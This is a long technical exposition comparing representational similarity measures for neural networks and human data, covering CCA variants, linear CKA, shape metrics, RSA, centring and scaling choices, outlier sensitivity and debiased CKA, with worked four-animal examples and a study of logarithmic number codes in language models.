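The practical argument for invariance to invertible linear transformations is that CCA can compare networks of different widths and architectures without matching their units. The other argument, as Kornblith and colleagues summarise it, is that the next layer's weights can undo any such transformation. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) adds that a layer's activations typically pass through a linear map and a shift before the network uses them.

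### Which directions count

Plain CCA gives every direction equal weight, which even its advocates saw as a problem. Raghu and colleagues imagine a layer A with 50 dimensions and two layers, B and C, with 200 each. Both contain all 50 dimensions of A, but the other 150 are noise in B and useful in C. CCA gives A the same score with B as with C, although A captures nearly everything of value in B and misses most of what C contains.

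Their remedy was singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which has two steps. It first finds the directions along which each representation varies most and keeps just enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on what remains, $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$:

$$\text{SVCCA}(X, Y) = \bar\rho_{\text{CCA}}(\tilde X, \tilde Y).$$

In tests on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest in a 512-unit layer gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. In one layer, 20 such directions did better than an approximation of them that used 100 individual units. These results are good evidence that useful information is spread across units, which supports ignoring rotations. They don't show that the relative size of directions is irrelevant, and SVCCA's first step uses that size to decide what to discard.

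Morcos and colleagues found that many canonical correlations were still changing after a network's accuracy had settled, and took the corresponding directions to be mostly noise. Instead of a cut-off, they proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations:

$$\text{PWCCA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |h_i \cdot c_j|.$$

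Here $c_j$ is column $j$ of $X$, and $h_i$ is the weighted sum $Xw_i$, scaled to length 1. The weights come only from $X$, so swapping the two representations can change the score.

PWCCA also lacks the invariance that motivated CCA. Suppose a network has one unit for size and another for a third pattern, which is 1 for the mouse and the tiger and −1 for the wasp and the cow. That pattern is uncorrelated with both size and danger, so the canonical correlations with the human table are 1 and 0, and CCA and PWCCA both give 0.5. Dividing the third pattern by 10 leaves CCA at 0.5 but raises PWCCA to $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$.

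Kornblith and colleagues introduced linear CKA to the comparison of neural networks as an alternative to this whole family:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert}.$$

As before, $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every column of $X$ and every column of $Y$. Multiplying the two tables of inner products between inputs entry by entry and adding up the products gives the same number. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

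All these scores subtract column means first and therefore ignore shifts. They differ in what else they ignore:

| Score | Every invertible linear transformation | Orthogonal transformations | Isotropic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Only if it keeps the same subspace | Yes | Yes |
| PWCCA | No | No | Yes |
| Linear regression | Only on the predicting side | Yes | Yes |
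| Linear CKA | No | Yes | Yes |

Unlike CCA, PWCCA is not invariant to every invertible linear transformation, as the example with the third pattern shows. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes it as if it were. The paper's experiment compares an image network's activations with a copy in which each unit has its own scaling factor. All the canonical correlations are then 1, so their weighted mean is 1 whatever the weights are. In the same experiment, SVCCA returned 0.97 to 0.99 because rescaling changed which directions it kept.

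### More units than inputs

Kornblith and colleagues made three objections to ignoring every invertible linear transformation, the first of which is a theorem. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two representations of the same $n$ inputs, each with $p \ge n$ units and with linearly independent rows. If a score $s$ is invariant to every invertible linear transformation of the representation, then $s(X, Y) = s(X', Y)$ for any $Y$.

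The proof constructs a transformation that carries one representation onto the other. The $n$ rows of $X$ are independent vectors in a $p$-dimensional space, so adding $p - n$ suitable rows makes an invertible square matrix $M$. The same procedure turns $X'$ into an invertible matrix $M'$. Now let $A = M^{-1}M'$. This matrix is invertible, and $MA = M'$. The first $n$ rows of that equation are $XA = X'$, so

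$$s(X, Y) = s(XA, Y) = s(X', Y).$$

Centring the columns lowers the threshold by one. With four animals, a centred column is a list of four numbers that add up to zero, and such lists form a three-dimensional space. Three units with random activations will almost always span that space, which contains the human columns for size and danger. CCA then gives the network a perfect score of 1, even though its activations are unrelated to the animals.

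The problem also arises with real datasets. For the 1,854 THINGS objects, any layer with 1,853 linearly independent columns after centring would have a CCA score of 1 against any human dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues also point out that some convolutional layers have more units than there are training images, and find it unnatural that a score should need more examples than were used to train the network.

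For convolutional networks, how soon the problem appears depends on how the researcher arranges the matrix. Suppose the researcher shows 10,000 images to a layer with 64 channels at each of 8 × 8 image positions. Treating every channel at every position as a separate unit gives 4,096 columns and 10,000 rows. Treating every position in every image as a separate input gives 64 columns and 640,000 rows, which is far from the theorem's threshold. Raghu and colleagues recommend the second arrangement for comparing the same layer in two networks, but it works only if positions in one network correspond to positions in the other.

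The theorem is a decisive argument against calculating plain CCA on a small set of inputs. It is a weaker argument about what CCA should ignore, because it doesn't apply when inputs comfortably outnumber units. Even with too few inputs, researchers can discard minor directions, penalise large weights or test the fitted correlations on new inputs. The first two methods give up part of the invariance, while testing on new inputs estimates the agreement a larger sample would show.

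### Scale in training and in trained networks

The second objection is that training depends on how much the inputs vary along each direction. In a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions with the most variance. Suppose a readout starts with zero weights and learns from two uncorrelated columns, one for size with a variance of 1 and one for danger with a variance of 0.01. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the remaining error in a column's weight by 1 minus a tenth of that column's variance. After 100 steps, $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, of the error for size remains, compared with $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, of the error for danger. If training stops there, the readout largely ignores danger, even though the information was available.

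Rotating the inputs of a linear model makes no such difference. According to Kornblith and colleagues, the same is true of neural networks whose initial weights favour no direction. A fixed rotation of the activations does not change the range of likely training paths, but an arbitrary linear transformation does. This justifies a measure that ignores rotations but not unequal stretches, though only when the network is trained by plain gradient descent. Many popular training methods adjust the step size for each weight separately, so rotations affect them too.

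The argument is strongest for claims about what a later layer or a new readout would learn from a representation. It is weaker for a trained network, because weights that have already compensated for a direction's low variance can recover the information in it as accurately as they would from a high-variance direction.

The third objection does concern trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar directions of high variance. Distances between inputs depend mostly on these directions, so they are similar across networks too. Methods that judge how alike two images look, or that copy the style of one image onto another, also use these distances successfully.

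A score that ignores all linear transformations cannot register this. Take three networks built from size, danger and the third pattern:

| Network | Large direction (×10) | Small direction (×1) | CCA with network 1 | Linear CKA with network 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size | Danger | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Size | Third pattern | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | Third pattern | Danger | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

Network 2 shares the large direction of network 1, and network 3 shares only the small one. CCA gives both the same similarity to network 1. Linear CKA scores network 2 as almost identical to network 1 and network 3 as almost unrelated to it.

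Large directions recur across training runs, which partly addresses the concern that distances might be accidents of one network. But this is evidence only that networks resemble each other, and people may not give the same directions the same importance.

### No stopping halfway

A compromise might seem possible, in which a score ignores rotations and the scale of each unit but nothing else. Applying those two changes in turn shows why it fails. Suppose the four animals have their original coordinates, and a researcher wants to double every distance along the diagonal from mouse to tiger. Rotating the square by 45 degrees brings that diagonal into line with the first column. Doubling that column and rotating back gives

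$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The tiger moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2) and the mouse from (−1, −1) to (−2, −2), while the wasp and the cow stay in place. None of the three steps changes the score, so the whole transformation cannot either. Steps of these kinds can produce any invertible linear transformation, so no such compromise exists.

CCA is in effect linear CKA calculated after making all the directions in $X$ and $Y$ equally large. Kornblith and colleagues show that replacing the columns of $X$ and $Y$ with perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same subspaces makes linear CKA equal to the mean squared version of CCA, apart from a factor that depends on the two widths.

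### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a test with a known answer. If two networks have the same architecture but different random starting points, each layer in one should score as most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other. They ran this test on ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and then on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using the transformers' activations at four points in each sublayer.

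| Score | Correct matches, convolutional networks | Correct matches, transformers (lowest and highest of four points) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, mean square | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

The result for convolutional networks did much to establish CKA. Most versions of CCA did no better than random guessing, which would be right about one time in ten. Changing SVCCA's 99% cut-off didn't improve its results.

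The transformer results are much less favourable to CKA. All the measures did better than chance, and the mean squared version of CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. Unlike the convolutional layers, the transformer layers all had the same width, and the inputs were 75,804 tokens. CCA's failure on convolutional networks may therefore be due in large part to wide layers that correlate well with almost anything. A mean score of 1.4% on those networks is well below chance, which suggests that CCA systematically matched the wrong layers.

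Another of their results complicates the explanation based on direction size. Used alone, the numerator of linear CKA is sensitive to unequal stretching, just as CKA is, but it matched only 22.2% of the convolutional layers. The numerator also changes with the overall size of the activations, which CKA's denominator cancels. CKA's success therefore depended on ignoring isotropic scaling.

The clearest evidence that the size of a direction matters comes from one step inside the transformers, where the network multiplies each channel by its own learned factor. CCA must give identical results before and after this step. Linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6% before the step to 95.6% after it, and only then did linear CKA show that attention sublayers resembled each other more than they resembled the sublayers between them. The learned factors therefore follow a pattern that recurs across networks,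 which CCA cannot detect.

It is less clear whether layer matching is the right criterion. The correct matches are known independently of any score, and a measure that fails to match the same layer across two training runs is hard to trust for subtler comparisons. But the test partly presupposes the answer to the dispute, because it assumes that neighbouring layers differ in a way a score should reflect. If one layer is nearly an invertible linear transformation of the layer before it, a researcher interested in what linear formulas can compute from a layer should want the two to receive the same score, and would then expect mismatches.

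A measure could also pass the test for the wrong reason. If early layers spread their variance over many directions and late layers concentrate it in a few, a measure that only counted the high-variance directions could match layers by depth without comparing what any direction represents. The test also contains no human data, so it cannot show whether a layer's high-variance directions matter to people. Other researchers have instead tested measures against differences in what networks do.

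### Shrinking the danger axis

A comparison with human data shows what each score misses. Suppose a network represents the four animals exactly as people do, and then its danger axis shrinks to a tenth of its length. Tiger and cow, which people place 2 apart, are now only 0.2 apart. Each column of the human table has a sum of squares of 4, so

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{4^2 + 0.4^2}{\sqrt{4^2 + 0.04^2}\,\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2}} \approx 0.714.$$

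| Danger axis in the network | CCA with the human table | Linear CKA with the human table |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| Halved | 1 | 0.857 |
| Shrunk tenfold | 1 | 0.714 |
| Deleted | 1, or 0.5 if averaged over both human columns | 0.707 |

CCA stays at 1 after the shrinkage. Under the usual rule of averaging over the columns of the narrower matrix, it also stays at 1 after the deletion, because the one remaining column matches the human size column perfectly. SVCCA stays at 1 too. After the tenfold shrinkage, danger accounts for just under 1% of the network's variance, so the 99% cut-off removes it and leaves a perfect match on size.

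Linear CKA falls as the danger axis shrinks, but its scores for a network with a small danger axis and a network with none differ by only 0.007. A linear formula can recover danger exactly from the first network and not at all from the second.

The explanation is in how CKA weights directions. Write $u_i$ for the main directions of $X$, as lists of $n$ numbers scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ for the sum of squares along each. Write $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ for the same quantities in $Y$. Then

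$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}(u_i \cdot v_j)^2, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i \cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

CKA weights each match between two directions by the variance along them. Variance scales with the square of length, so shrinking the danger direction tenfold cuts its contribution a hundredfold. This weighting can also let a few high-variance directions or a few unusual inputs dominate the score.

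In this example, a network that loses one of two equally important concepts still has a linear CKA of 0.707, which could be mistaken for fairly strong agreement. In general, a network that keeps $r$ out of $m$ equally large, uncorrelated human dimensions and nothing else has a linear CKA of $\sqrt{r/m}$, so keeping a quarter of the dimensions still gives 0.5.

### From a group of transformations to a distance

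Two years after the layer-matching test, Williams and colleagues offered a method that lets researchers choose what to ignore and then builds a distance around that choice. The researcher picks a group $G$ of transformations and defines the distance as the smallest gap that remains after the best alignment:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{T \in G} \lVert X - YT \rVert.$$

If $G$ contains only permutations, the distance does not depend on the order of the units. If $G$ contains all orthogonal transformations, the distance is also unchanged by rotations and reflections.

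This defines a proper distance between representations, with those that $G$ can align counting as the same, on two conditions. The transformations must form a group, so that aligning $Y$ with $X$ is equivalent to aligning $X$ with $Y$. They must also preserve distances. To see why, let $T_1$ be the best alignment of $Y$ with $X$, and $T_2$ the best alignment of $Z$ with $Y$. Then $T_2T_1$ is also in the group, and

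$$d(X, Z) \le \lVert X - ZT_2T_1 \rVert \le \lVert X - YT_1 \rVert + \lVert YT_1 - ZT_2T_1 \rVert = d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z).$$

The last step holds because applying $T_1$ to both $Y$ and $ZT_2$ does not change the gap between them. The resulting triangle inequality means that if a network is close to a second network, and the second is close to the human data, the first cannot be far from the human data.

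Invertible linear transformations fail the second condition, because they can stretch and shrink the gap. The solution is to remove differences in scale first and then allow only orthogonal transformations. For centred $X$, Williams and colleagues define

$$X_\alpha = X\left(\alpha I + (1-\alpha)(X^{\top}X)^{-1/2}\right),$$

and measure the angle between $X_\alpha$ and the best rotation of $Y_\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, all directions become equally large, and the angle is the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation. With $\alpha = 1$, the original sizes remain. For the network with the shrunken danger axis, the angle to the human table is 0° at $\alpha = 0$, 23° at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 39° at $\alpha = 1$. Deleting the axis gives 45° at $\alpha = 1$. The arccosines of the two CKA scores are 44.4° and 45°, so the rotation-based angle separates a small axis from a missing one more clearly,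 mainly because it weights directions by length and not by the square of length.

A drawback of intermediate values of $\alpha$ is that the measure is not invariant to isotropic scaling, so the 23° would change if someone doubled all the activations.

Taking the arccosine of the similarity also matters. Many researchers instead use 1 minus the similarity as a distance, which can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose two representations are each at an angle of 30° to a third, on opposite sides of it, and therefore 60° apart. Their distances to the third are 0.13 each, but the distance between them is 0.5, which is more than the other two combined. Williams and colleagues used 1 minus the rotation-based similarity and found such violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and about 10% of 100,000 pairs of artificial networks. The choice of formula also changed how the brain regions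 clustered.

The method can also account for structure that CCA and CKA normally ignore. If a researcher treats every channel at every position in an image as a separate unit, both scores stay the same when the positions are scrambled in the same way for every image. Williams and colleagues built a distance for convolutional layers that ignores rotations among channels and shifts across the image, but no other rearrangement of positions, so it distinguishes the scrambled version from the original.

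A proper distance is useful for clustering and for comparing thousands of networks, but any suitable group of transformations produces one. The mathematics doesn't determine which group fits a particular claim.

### The cost of reading a small direction

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, found a common interpretation of the two scores. Suppose a linear readout with weights $w$ tries to reproduce a target $z$, such as a danger rating for each input. It maximises

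$$\frac{1}{n}z^{\top}Xw - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{n}\lVert Xw \rVert^2 + b\lVert w \rVert^2\right).$$

The term with $a$ penalises large outputs, and the term with $b$ penalises large weights. The similarity score is how well the outputs of the best readouts from two representations match, averaged over many random targets and normalised. This score is linear CKA with only the penalty on weights, and the mean squared version of CCA with only the penalty on outputs, provided in the CCA case that the two representations have equal numbers of columns.

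Reading danger from the shrunken axis at full strength takes weights ten times as large. CCA does not penalize large weights, so shrinking the axis changes nothing. Under CKA's penalty, the best readout of danger has a hundredth of the strength of the best readout of size. CKA's description is more realistic if a later stage of the network is noisy or has difficulty developing large weights. CCA's is more realistic if that stage's weights are already large enough and the noise is negligible.

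A researcher can also use a measure that falls between CCA and linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CCA with a penalty on weights moves towards linear CKA as the penalty grows. They saw little use for this version in exploratory work, because someone has to choose the size of the penalty. But using either score alone also involves choosing a penalty, which is zero for CCA and arbitrarily large for linear CKA. Almudévar and Ortega make a similar point, that a measure's invariances implicitly define the family of predictors it uses to compare representations.

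The random targets are a weakness for comparisons with people, because they are equally likely to point in any direction and most correspond to no human concept. Harvey and colleagues' formula also allows other distributions of targets, so a researcher could instead average over concepts that people use.

### The dispute now

In practice, CKA has prevailed. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as widely used for both artificial and biological networks. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) attributes its popularity partly to the fact that it ignores rotations and isotropic scaling without first discarding any directions. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) shows that CKA and RSA are largely equivalent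 once RSA includes a centring step.

The theoretical case for CCA is stronger now than it was in 2017. Where the theorem of Roeder and colleagues applies, models with identical output probabilities have last hidden layers related by an invertible linear transformation. Nielsen and colleagues note that CCA-based scores reach their maximum for such pairs. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) concludes that, from this point of view, measures that ignore linear transformations are the most natural choice, though it says the most appropriate measure remains unsettled.

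CKA can fail badly by this standard. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can approach zero for two representations that a linear map matches exactly. In the four-animal example, if one network gives size ten times the scale of danger and another does the reverse, CCA is 1 and linear CKA is 0.02. As with the two systems that Muttenthaler and colleagues imagined, 0.02 is an error if the researcher is asking what information the networks contain, but not if the question is how far apart they place the animals.

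The right invariance depends on the kind of human data. Unequally stretching a map built from similarity judgments changes the relative distances that represent those judgments, so CCA, which ignores such stretching, is too invariant for these maps. Linear CKA is not invariant enough for ratings, whose units are arbitrary. For example, doubling all the danger ratings lowers a perfect model's score from 1 to 0.857.

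A researcher can avoid this by standardising each column of ratings before calculating CKA. Standardising does not mean ignoring every linear transformation, because rotating the rating columns is not admissible. But it does give size and danger equal weight by convention.

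## Shift, scale and dominant directions

CCA and linear CKA treat unequal stretching differently, but both ignore shifting every input's representation by the same amount or scaling all of them equally. These are the mildest invariances, and researchers often build them in during preprocessing without giving a reason. Some claims, however, are partly about the origin or the scale.

### What centring and normalising remove

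Centring subtracts each column's mean. If $\bar x$ is the average of the rows $x_i$, shifting every row by $b$ also shifts the average by $b$, so

$$(x_i + b) - (\bar x + b) = x_i - \bar x.$$

Normalising divides the centred matrix by its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying all the activations by $a$ also multiplies that size by $a$, so the factor cancels. Linear CKA includes both centring and normalising.

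How RSA gets similar invariances depends on the distance it uses. Euclidean distances don't depend on the origin, so they need no centring, and correlating two tables of distances removes the effect of their scale. Cosine similarity divides each row by its own length, so scale doesn't affect it even when the scale differs between inputs. But it measures angles from the origin, and a shift changes those angles.

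| Score, without extra preprocessing | Same shift for all inputs | Isotropic scaling | Separate scale for each input | Increasing function of the table's entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Changes | Changes |
| Euclidean RSA, ordinary correlation | Ignores | Ignores | Changes | Changes |
| Cosine RSA, ordinary correlation | Changes | Ignores | Ignores | Changes |
| Euclidean RSA, rank correlation | Ignores | Ignores | Changes | Ignores |
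| Cosine RSA, rank correlation | Changes | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

Suppose a network represents the four animals exactly as people do, and we then add (3, 3) to each animal's coordinates. The mouse moves from (−1, −1) to (2, 2) and the tiger from (1, 1) to (4, 4).

| Pair | Distance, before and after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and tiger | 2.83 | −1 | 1 |
| Wasp and cow | 2.83 | −1 | 0.80 |
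| Each of the other four pairs | 2 | 0 | 0.95 |

Mouse and tiger now point in the same direction instead of opposite ones. Linear CKA with the human table stays at 1, and so does Euclidean RSA. If the researcher compares the network's cosine distances with people's original distances, the RSA score falls from 1.00 to 0.37 with ordinary correlation and to 0 with rank correlation.

Another popular distance, 1 minus the correlation between two rows, also involves centring, but it subtracts each input's mean across the units. It therefore does not change when a constant is added to all of one input's activations, but it can change when a shift moves some units more than others.

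### When zero carries meaning

A shift in a representation is often arbitrary, because the network's next layer can compensate for it. If that layer computes $Wh + c$, changing its constant to $c - Wb$ cancels a shift of $b$. A linear probe with an adjustable constant can do the same. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that shifting all the inputs together does not change a measure of how well a flat boundary can separate one class of inputs from another.

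Normalisation layers can make the origin matter. RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square, leaves the original mouse and tiger at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). After the shift, it turns both into (1, 1), and no later layer that reads only this output can distinguish them. CKA calculated before the normalisation would still be 1, so it has excess invariance here for a claim about what the rest of the network can use.

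In human data, zero can also mean that a concept is absent. For example, the feature "wings" might have a value of 1 for the wasp and 0 for the mouse and the cow. The product for mouse and cow is 0, because neither has wings. The column's mean is 1/3, so after centring both have −1/3 and their product is 1/9. Centring therefore assumes that people count a shared lack of wings as a similarity, which may be right for some judgments. In Tversky's model, however, a feature raises the similarity of two items only if both have it.

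The centre also depends on which inputs the researcher chose. With the shifted animals, centring on (3, 3) restores the cosine of −1 between mouse and tiger. If the set contained enough large, dangerous animals to move the centre to (6, 6), the cosine would be 1 again. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Ramírez in which subtracting the mean changed the order of similarities and could make clearly different tables look highly correlated, or the reverse.

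### When size carries meaning

A comparison with people must usually ignore overall scale, since nothing makes one unit of activation equal to one point on a rating slider. At a network's output, though, scale can determine how confident the network is. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph scores, known as logits, of 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.73.$$

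Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.73 for "cat" and 0.27 for "dog", matching the proportions of people who choose each label. Doubling both logits for every photograph raises this photograph's probability of "cat" to 0.88, which no longer matches people's labels, although the classifier still chooses "cat" and CKA between the old and new logits is 1. Adding 2 to the "dog" logit of every photograph instead lowers this photograph's probability of "cat" to 0.27, and CKA is again 1.

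A normalisation layer in the network may discard the scale of each input, in which case cosine similarity discards nothing that the next step uses. For human ratings, however, cosine similarity may discard too much. An animal rated 0.5 for both size and danger has a cosine of 1 with the tiger, so the measure does not distinguish a moderately large and dangerous animal from a very large and dangerous one.

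Neuroscientists have tried to choose between these distances by experiment, with mixed results. Dujmović and colleagues cite one broad comparison in which the best distance varied between studies but was consistent across brain regions within each study.

### Logarithmic and linear codes for numbers

Applying an increasing function to the distances doesn't change their rank correlation, but applying one to the quantity a network represents can. Suppose one network places numbers along a line at their own values and another places them at their base-10 logarithms. Both put 1, 2, 10 and 12 in the same order. In the linear code, the distance from 1 to 2 is 1 and the distance from 10 to 12 is 2. In the logarithmic code, these distances are 0.30 and 0.08, so their order is reversed.

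Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used this difference to address a disagreement about language models. One group had found that models space numbers logarithmically, while another had concluded from linear probes that the code was linear. Cacioli gave two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five different sentences. After averaging the activations for each number, Cacioli calculated the distances between all 325 pairs and used rank correlation to compare them with the distances each code predicts. In Llama's best layers, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic code and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one.

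The logarithmic code also fitted better in each of the 16 later layers examined in both models, for durations and lengths as well as numbers. Cosine and Euclidean distances gave the same result every time, so it didn't depend on the choice of origin. A power law, which can compress large values less than a logarithm does, sometimes fitted durations better than either code.

Cacioli argues that linear probes succeed because the compression is smooth, which makes the code nearly linear over short ranges. That can't be the whole explanation if the code is a single logarithmic coordinate, because a linear function of the logarithm accounts for only about three quarters of the variance in numbers spread evenly up to 1,000. A probe could do better on a code that curves through several dimensions, and such a code is compatible with a high rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the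 distances. Cacioli therefore claims only that the distances are compressed, not that the model stores a logarithm.

Whether the two codes agree therefore depends on the claim. Both put numbers in the same order, which is all that ordinal data record, but they differ in which pairs of numbers are most alike. People are closer to the logarithmic code in this respect, because how easily they tell two quantities apart depends mainly on the ratio between them.

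A human-like arrangement of numbers did not guarantee human-like judgments. When the models chose the larger of two quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama needed a difference of about 20% to tell them apart reliably, which is within the human range, while Mistral needed 53%. Both performed at chance on durations and lengths, although the distances between their representations of these were also logarithmic. But these questions mixed units, and the models represented "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" quite differently, so they may have failed to convert units rather than to compare magnitudes.

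### When a few inputs dominate

Shifting all the inputs together has no effect on CKA, but shifting only some of them can change it drastically. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived what happens when a share $\rho$ of the inputs stays in place and the rest move a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered representation approaches

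$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x_i \rVert^2} \cdot \sqrt{D}.$$

The original representation is centred, and $m$ is the mean of the inputs that stay. $D$ is the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. It estimates how many directions the data effectively use. The direction of the move doesn't appear in the formula.

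In the square of four animals, $D = 2$ and each animal has a squared length of 2. If only the tiger moves, $\rho = 3/4$ and the other three have mean (−1/3, −1/3), so the limit is $3 \times \frac{1}{9} \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.47$. With 10,000 inputs and $D = 100$, moving one typical input and leaving the other 9,999 in place takes CKA towards 0.001.

The input has to move a long way for this to happen. In that example, by a rough calculation, CKA is still about 0.7 when the outlier has moved some 30 times the typical distance from the centre. A whole class can have the same effect by moving a much shorter distance. Davari and colleagues tested this on the last hidden layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, moving one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell almost to 0, although the same linear classifier classified more than 90% of images correctly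 both before and after the move.

The direction of the shift affects separability but not the limit of CKA. Lowering the two dangerous animals by 2 on the danger axis would make the wasp coincide with the mouse and the tiger with the cow. Raising them would keep the two groups apart.

This experiment is good evidence that CKA does not measure whether classes are separable. It is weaker evidence of an error in CKA, because moving a class a long way changes the distances between inputs, and a score for distances should reflect that. The more serious problem is how much weight CKA gives the change. The same weighting can also make the score too high. If two networks both place the tiger far from everything else, their CKA is close to 1 however differently they arrange the other animals. According to Davari and colleagues, earlier work traced the high CKA between later layers of large networks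 to a few dominant inputs of this kind.

Davari and colleagues also changed CKA by retraining a network that had 85.9% accuracy. They trained it to keep its outputs while matching a chosen table of CKA scores between its layers. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, with accuracies of 85.5% and 85.4%. They also produced tables that looked like a Christmas tree and a sword, with accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%. In one of the altered networks, part of a single class had moved away from the rest, as the theorem would suggest, although the training objective didn't require this. These results show that accuracy doesn't determine CKA. But because ordinary training doesn't aim for a particular CKA table, we can't infer from them how much CKA varies between normal networks. Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not occur in many applications, and recommend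 using several measures.

Rescaling individual units can cause a similar imbalance, and *Contravariance Theory* proposes a "canonical" CKA that corrects for it. One version weights each essential group of units equally, whatever its scale. If such a score also ignored rotations, it would be as permissive as CCA, so it suits only researchers who have a reason to treat the units' own axes as special.

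### Too few inputs

CKA can also be high when two representations have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two matrices of random numbers with $n$ rows and with $p$ and $q$ columns:

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{n+1}{p}\right)\left(1 + \frac{n+1}{q}\right)}}.$$

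If both matrices have far more columns than rows, this is close to 1 because of the diagonal of each table of inner products, which compares every input with itself. The diagonal entries are always positive, and with many random columns they are much larger than the others, so the two tables look alike.

The problem is worst in brain research, where there are few inputs. Murphy and colleagues used scans of three people who viewed 720 THINGS images. The primary visual cortex had 997 measurement points on average, and a face-selective region in the left hemisphere had 112. If the data were pure noise, the formula would give these regions CKA scores of about 0.76 and 0.37 with a network layer of 100,000 units. A researcher might conclude that the layer resembles the primary visual cortex twice as much as the face-selective region, although the regions differ only in their number of measurement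 points. For noise with the dimensions of a larger comparison, between 66 human dimensions of the 1,854 THINGS objects and a layer with 4,096 units, the formula gives 0.15.

The corrected estimator sets the diagonal of each table to zero and centres what remains. If $A$ is the table with its diagonal removed, $r_i$ is the sum of row $i$ and $t$ is the sum of all entries, the new entries for $i \ne j$ are

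$$\tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij} - \frac{r_i + r_j}{n-2} + \frac{t}{(n-1)(n-2)}.$$

Debiased CKA then compares two such tables as ordinary CKA does. It is still invariant to shifts, rotations and isotropic scaling, but unlike ordinary CKA, it can be negative.

Murphy and colleagues compared ordinary and debiased CKA on real brain data and on the same data with the images shuffled, so that each brain response was paired with the wrong image. In brain scans, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairing than for the shuffled one, and in magnetic recordings of brain activity it was no higher. Debiased CKA was near zero for shuffled data and positive for correctly paired brain scans. In the scans, it also reproduced a known pattern in which early visual regions match early network layers, but it showed no agreement in the magnetic recordings.

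Debiased CKA has a different problem when the recorded units are a small sample of a larger population. Chun and colleagues show that it then underestimates agreement, by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{D_X - 1}{p}\right)\left(1 + \frac{D_Y - 1}{q}\right)}},$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the participation ratios of the full populations, and $p$ and $q$ are the numbers of units recorded. If two identical populations each use 300 dimensions and the researcher records 200 units from each, a true CKA of 1 appears as about 0.40. Their own estimator corrects for the sampling of units as well as inputs. This matters for brain recordings, but much less for artificial networks, where researchers can usually record every unit in a layer.

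A more general correction compares a score with the scores from shuffled inputs. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffle the inputs many times and find the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. They report the original score $s$ as $(s - \tau)/(1 - \tau)$, or as zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. They apply the same procedure to the best score among many pairs of layers, because deeper networks offer more chances of a high score by luck.

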